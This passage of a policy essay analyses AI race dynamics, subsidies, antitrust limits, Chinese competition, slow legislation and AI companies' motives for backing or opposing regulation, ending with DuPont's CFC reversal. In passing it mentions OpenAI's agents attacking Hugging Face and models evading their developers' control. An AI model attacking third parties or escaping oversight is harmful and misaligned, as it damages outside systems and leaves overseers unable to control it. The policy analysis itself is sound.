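For example, suppose a company doubles its spending on both safety and performance, α and β are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If θ is 1.5, the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety work lowers it, and the probability of avoiding a disaster falls to 88 percent. If θ is 0.5, the safety work has the larger effect and the probability rises to 91 percent. A tax on chips would therefore help if θ is 1.5 but do harm if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ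 for frontier models.

Subsidies are just as hard to target. A large enough subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind, but it would also come close to creating a monopoly. A small subsidy may increase the danger by narrowing the gap between two companies. Even helping the more safety-conscious company often backfires unless it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, so a government would need to know a lot about the companies to choose one safely.

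Tsoy's proposal to subsidise the provider's safety work is easier to defend because the money pays for safety directly. But the companies in Gan's race would respond to safer models by speeding up, so even this subsidy would work best alongside a limit on pace.

### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree on a common limit among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If every seller delays a better product, customers have to wait because they can't buy it elsewhere. An agreement to slow AI for safety reasons would have the same effect.

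Gan notes that American courts judge some joint research and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. He would treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that exempting them from antitrust law would be harmless. If all companies slowed their research, customers might get more service from existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

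The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warned that regular meetings on safety standards among signatories of the White House Accord might raise antitrust concerns. A company worried about this may share test methods but refuse to discuss when it will train its next model, which its rivals would need to know to coordinate their pace. A statute that set a limit on pace would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on safety and pace, with a government official present to keep prices and customers out of the discussion.

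### Rivals outside the rule

An American limit on speed doesn't bind a company that develops its models in China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept their current pace, an American rule that delayed progress by more than this would end that lead.

In Gan's scenario, a six-month delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 61 percent, and a twelve-month delay would lower it to 47 percent. The common rule that is best for the three companies would take more than four years longer than the race. An American law alone could therefore achieve a substantial part of the benefit, but not all. These figures exclude any danger from Chinese models and any extra danger if American companies rushed to catch up afterwards.

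The lead need not shrink by a month for every month of delay, because some followers depend on the leader's progress. They learn from its published findings or train on its models' answers, so they would slow down too if it did. To protect the lead, Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has time for reasonable precautions, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei believes.

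A country can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does. But a company can release its model elsewhere first, as Qi points out, or use it at home without selling it. Jensen and colleagues add that governments have a reason to regulate too little, because each wants its own companies to beat foreign ones. For American and Chinese companies to both slow down for long without fear of falling behind, they would need comparable limits and a way to check that both sides follow them.

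### Laws that take longer than a crunch period

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than 18 months before the law takes effect. Gan's entire takeoff would take less time than that. California's SB 53 took effect sooner, just over three months after the governor signed it in September 2025, but he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. AB 1405's registration requirement will begin more than two years after the law was enacted.

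Federal law could take just as long. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto. After a bill passes, an agency still has to hire experts, define its tests and defend its decisions in court. Pachocki warns that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Amodei therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work on a law.

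Legislators can prepare for a crunch period without knowing when it will begin. They could pass a limit now that takes effect when an independent evaluator finds that AI has, say, tripled the pace of research at any frontier company. The law could name the evaluator, give it access beforehand and let an agency update the tests without a new vote. Companies would know the rule in advance, and none would have to slow down alone when the threshold was reached. They would also have a reason to keep the measured pace below the threshold, so the evaluator would need access to unreleased models and to the staff who use them.

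## Why companies ask for regulation or resist it

Whether legislators pass such a limit depends partly on the companies it would bind, and by late 2026 several were publicly asking for regulation. Some may have wanted a safer industry, but a company can also back a law to burden its competitors or to avoid a stricter one. A company's motive affects which bill it will support.

### Reasons to support a rule

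A company may want the whole industry to slow down even if it would lose money by slowing down alone. In the earlier dollar example, each of three racing companies has a stake worth $48 billion, after allowing for delay and the risk of catastrophe. If a law made all three finish a year later, each stake would be worth about $98 billion under Gan's formulas. A company that cared only about money could therefore lobby for a delay it would never choose by itself.

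A rule can also cost a large company's smaller rivals a greater share of their revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 40 percent for one that brings in $50 million. When an industry or its largest companies shape a law to suit themselves, critics call it regulatory capture.

A company can forestall a strict law by backing a mild one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett applied this reasoning to voluntary measures, but a statute may work even better, because legislators who have just passed a law on a subject seldom return to it soon.

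Finally, a company may want one national law in place of many state laws. Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers argued for pre-emption. Schruers heads a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. He warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would bear the heaviest burden.

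These reasons predict different conduct:

| Reason for support | What the company should do | What would count against this reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wants restraint it can't afford alone | Back limits on its own speed, with outside checks and penalties | It asks for shared limits but resists enforcement |
| The rule costs rivals more | Back duties it already meets and oppose exemptions for small developers | It backs duties that would cost it more than its rivals |
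| A mild rule forestalls a strict one | Start supporting a law when a stricter one looks likely, and prefer the weaker bill | It asks for more than legislators are considering |
| It wants one national law | Accept a national law as strict as the strictest state's | It wants state laws frozen with little to replace them |

A company can have several of these reasons at once, and its managers may disagree with one another.

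### Reasons to oppose one

A company that objects to a rule's cost will probably drop its opposition if legislators make the rule cheaper to follow. One that fears delay will probably accept paperwork but oppose waiting periods and requirements for government approval. One worried mainly about foreign competition will probably accept limits at home once China has similar limits or can't buy the chips it needs to catch up.

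Companies that doubt the danger oppose regulation more broadly. Suppose a company with a $200 billion stake thinks the takeoff has only a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A year's delay would cost it about $6 billion in interest, while removing the danger completely would gain it only $2 billion on average. The company would therefore oppose the delay even if every rival had to obey and compliance were free. New evidence of danger could change its mind.

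### What the companies did about California's bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans, audits and a way to shut models down, and would have let the state sue over serious failures. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers out of California and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Meta's main objection was that the bill would hold developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them.

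Anthropic first asked legislators to cut from the bill most of the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Legislators weakened the bill in response to objections like these, and in August 2024 Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This change of position is what we would expect if Anthropic objected to particular costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill, which suggests that they objected to more than those costs.

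Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed SB 1047, which fits both a fear of AI and a wish to catch up with competitors. He had warned about AI for years, but xAI was well behind OpenAI, so a law that slowed the leaders would have helped it. In March 2023, he had both signed the call for a six-month pause and set up xAI.

SB 53, passed a year later, mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature voted. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. TechNet, a trade group to which Google and Meta belong, lobbied against the bill, though Meta called it a positive step after the governor signed it. The milder law attracted more support, as one would expect from companies that dislike cost and delay. That support is weaker evidence that any of them wanted restraint,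 because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Pre-emption and election money

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to relieve companies of hundreds of state AI bills, and suggested a voluntary partnership with government in their place. Google also asked that month for federal law to pre-empt state AI laws. OpenAI's offer would have replaced binding rules with voluntary ones, whereas a company that mainly wanted consistency could have proposed California's standard for the whole country. When Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that summer, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

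People and companies on opposite sides of this dispute supplied much of the money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. It campaigned for light national rules, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own super PACs, mainly on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

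Protecting small startups doesn't explain the campaign against Bores, because his law puts its main duties on the largest developers. Concern about cost, delay or a patchwork of state laws explains it better. Anthropic's donation is harder to explain as a bid for mild rules, because it helped candidates who might later vote for strict ones. However, $20 million is a small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

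Companies also faced little threat of strict laws at the start of the year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill similar to SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The employees' letter and OpenAI's call for law

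On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

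The signatories wanted the government to make sure that AI development could be slowed later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is reasonable evidence that the staff want shared restraint, since many of them own shares that might lose value if the industry slowed. It is weaker evidence that the companies want it, because the endorsement committed them to nothing.

On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules. Eighteen months earlier it had wanted a voluntary partnership. In between, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and senators had begun to investigate. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having learned something about the danger, but also with it expecting regulation anyway and wanting to influence the rules.

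### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic provided a clearer test when it wrote its own bill. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block unsafe models. The company's draft bill, which became public on 16 October, included tests and outside evaluators but limited the government's power to block models.

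Under the draft, the government could have stopped a model only if grave harm was imminent, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The Commerce Department would have needed a judge's approval, and no other federal agency could have acted.

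According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a House draft from June defined catastrophic risk in the same way, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The draft used the definition to set which risks a company must manage in advance, whereas Anthropic also used it, with the word "imminent" added, to set when the government could step in. Once a risk is imminent, it might be too late to stop a model that is already acting on its own.

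Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found that Anthropic's draft had stronger pre-emption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, which the lawmakers who wrote the House draft had introduced in the summer. He thought Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to protect its business.

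Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said pre-emption should be narrow and come in exchange for a generally stronger national policy, and he promised to revise the pre-emption part (his statement is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

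Anthropic also had a reason to fear the executive branch. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it suspend its newest models, and the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A company with that experience might want a judge involved even if it sincerely favoured strict rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar point about the draft's weak shutdown power. This fear doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to override state disclosure laws, which gave the president no power over the company.

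On this evidence, the draft fits the wish for a mild national law better than the wish for restraint. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the amount alone doesn't show which kind of law it wanted.

### The essays of 30 November

By the end of November, Democrats had won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their vote.

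Amodei then asked for much more than his company's draft had contained: the waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, a government power to block training as well as release, and freedom for states to adopt stronger protections. Although the timing fits a company adjusting to a law it could no longer avoid, the FRONTIER Act contains no such wait, and a company trying to forestall strict rules would be unlikely to propose a new one. The wait would also set a company back more if its models were better at research, and Anthropic says its own models already do much of that work.

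Bullock called it a very good essay but said he didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill, its own, and that this bill attempted none of what Amodei now described. He proposed that somebody write a strong bill so that Anthropic would have to publicly support or oppose it. This would be a better test than another essay, because to support the bill the company would have to accept particular definitions and penalties.

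Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared capability limits a few hours after Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call competition good for progress and choice but want limits on it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Companies have trouble trusting one another when they can't see one another's work, which is a good reason to want a common rule.

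However, OpenAI didn't say who would enforce the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, inspector or penalty. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts their proposed agreement between companies, which gives governments no specific role, with Amodei's call for law. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules in September, so it may have left enforcement for later. Until it specifies enforcement, Altman and Brockman's proposal commits OpenAI to less than Amodei's would commit Anthropic.

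Google's leaders have been less specific. Demis Hassabis proposed in the summer that an industry body modelled on the one for American stockbrokers should oversee frontier AI. On 30 November he endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Both proposals leave open how much Google would have to change.

### Fixed costs and small developers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

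Suppose an outside test costs $500,000. A frontier company that releases four models a year would pay $2 million. A small firm that adapts an open model separately for 40 hospitals might need 40 tests, which would cost $20 million, and could go out of business even though its models were less dangerous. The hospitals might then buy from the frontier company.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual research spending on AI is above $1 billion. The small firm in the example would be exempt. A company trying to crush startups would not have proposed this exemption, so Sacks's charge is weak against Anthropic's framework.

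His objection is stronger against a threshold based on computing power alone. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he complained that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models. As chips get cheaper, more small developers would cross the cutoff each year. But exempting every small developer would also be risky, because a small company can release a dangerous model that anyone can download and alter.

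According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks has also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic has delayed a training run without it. But a company that slows down alone bears most of the burden and removes much less risk than a common limit would. Sacks's question is fairer when put to a company that warns of disaster without taking even the less burdensome precautions open to it.

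### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require, and that Anthropic can revise its own promises when they get in its way.

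Exempting startups doesn't answer this objection. Suppose a law requires exactly the tests that one frontier company already runs. Its large rivals would have to hire staff and change their methods, but the company wouldn't. The law might be good, but the company would have little reason to suggest a better test that it couldn't pass.

Karpf is also doubtful about embedded evaluators, because they depend on the companies they inspect if those companies pay them well, and the best will leave for jobs at AI companies if they are paid poorly. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Supervisors inside banks have more influence because the government requires banks to have them and can punish the banks.

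His claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself doesn't fit the record, since Amodei had asked for mandatory tests in June and called on governments to require evaluators in September. But someone who wants binding rules can still try to write them to suit his company, as Anthropic's October draft illustrates. Legislators can reduce this danger by taking technical advice from companies but having a public agency choose the tests and pay the evaluators.

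### Open models and a complete ban

Developers of open models have a different objection, which is that a law requiring monitoring or a way to shut a model down could in effect prohibit open release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and switch it off, but a developer who publishes the weights can do neither. Open models let outside researchers study AI and give customers an alternative to a few powerful companies. A law that stopped open release would protect the companies that sell access to closed models, including some that asked for the law.

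California's legislators partly answered this in 2024 by limiting SB 1047's shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled. Testing before release is harder to argue against. Because nobody can recall published weights, a mistake is more serious than with a model on a company's own servers. That risk justifies strict tests for the most capable open models, but not for the many that are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

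Casar and Sanders object that every proposal from the companies would let them continue. Sanders says a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas. If employees already doubt that they can control their newest models, and no test reliably shows what a model will do, an approval system could allow a model it was meant to stop. A ban also leaves companies less to negotiate over than a permit system does.

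Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. A permanent American ban that China didn't share would give up the American lead, but the same objection applies to any long delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills to tighten export controls, which would protect the lead under either policy, but only temporarily without an agreement that both countries could verify.

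A profit-seeking company could sincerely support pacing and still oppose a ban on superintelligence, because pacing postpones the reward for moving fast, while a ban would permanently remove much of it. Since the companies stand to lose from a ban, legislators should not treat their judgment that it is unnecessary as independent advice.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In a well-documented reversal, DuPont fought limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and later supported them. It was the world's largest maker of these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone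 layer. This was in effect an if-then commitment in which DuPont would judge the evidence itself.

The company spent about $15 million looking for substitutes, then largely stopped around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made further American limits unlikely. It knew of chemicals that might work, but they would cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily.

In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs in September 1986, a year before governments agreed on one in the Montreal Protocol. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence didn't support dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Eleven days later, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over populated regions too, and linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs. On 24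 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

The prospect of regulation explains DuPont's change in 1986 better than its acceptance of the science does, because Heckert was still disputing the need for deep cuts 18 months later. A lawsuit had put the American environmental agency under pressure to act, and a purely American limit would have hurt DuPont while European producers carried on. A treaty would bind those rivals too and create a market for substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) gives particular weight to the profit DuPont could expect from that market. The new scientific evidence better explains the decision of March 1988, which came straight after it and went well beyond the treaty's 50 percent cut.

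The prospect of regulation also affected whether DuPont had a substitute to offer. The company reduced its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded, which later made a quick phase-out harder. AI companies could do the same with safety research. They have a reason to work on proof of safety now if they expect a law to require it soon. Otherwise, they can spend the money on capability.

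DuPont could accept regulation of CFCs more easily than an AI company could accept regulation of frontier models. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and it could sell refrigerator makers a different gas. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable second business, and nobody has invented a substitute for a frontier model that earns as much with less risk.

### Whether support comes early enough

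OpenAI's leaders called for regulation long before the incidents of 2026. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed international oversight of superintelligence. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reports that they did not want licences or audits for weaker systems. They feared that rules for lesser technology would distract from the real danger, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Their proposal would not have applied to any model then on sale. The following year, OpenAI opposed a California bill to regulate large models.

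Anthropic moved earlier, but it too waited for visible danger before asking for binding rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic backed disclosure first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real problems. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model convinced him in 2026 that the time for stronger rules had come, and he worried that policymakers were already at least a year behind. He then asked Congress for the kind of power to act before harm that Anthropic had asked California to mostly give up in 2024.

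Waiting for evidence produces a better-targeted law if the danger grows slowly. DuPont supported limits on CFCs 12 years after the first warning. CFCs did lasting damage in the meantime, but governments still had time to agree on a treaty. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules only about two months after the Hugging Face attack. But after a company changes its mind, a law still has to be passed and take effect. If the new Congress passed one in January 2027 and it took as long to come into force as New York's RAISE Act, it would take effect in the summer of 2028.
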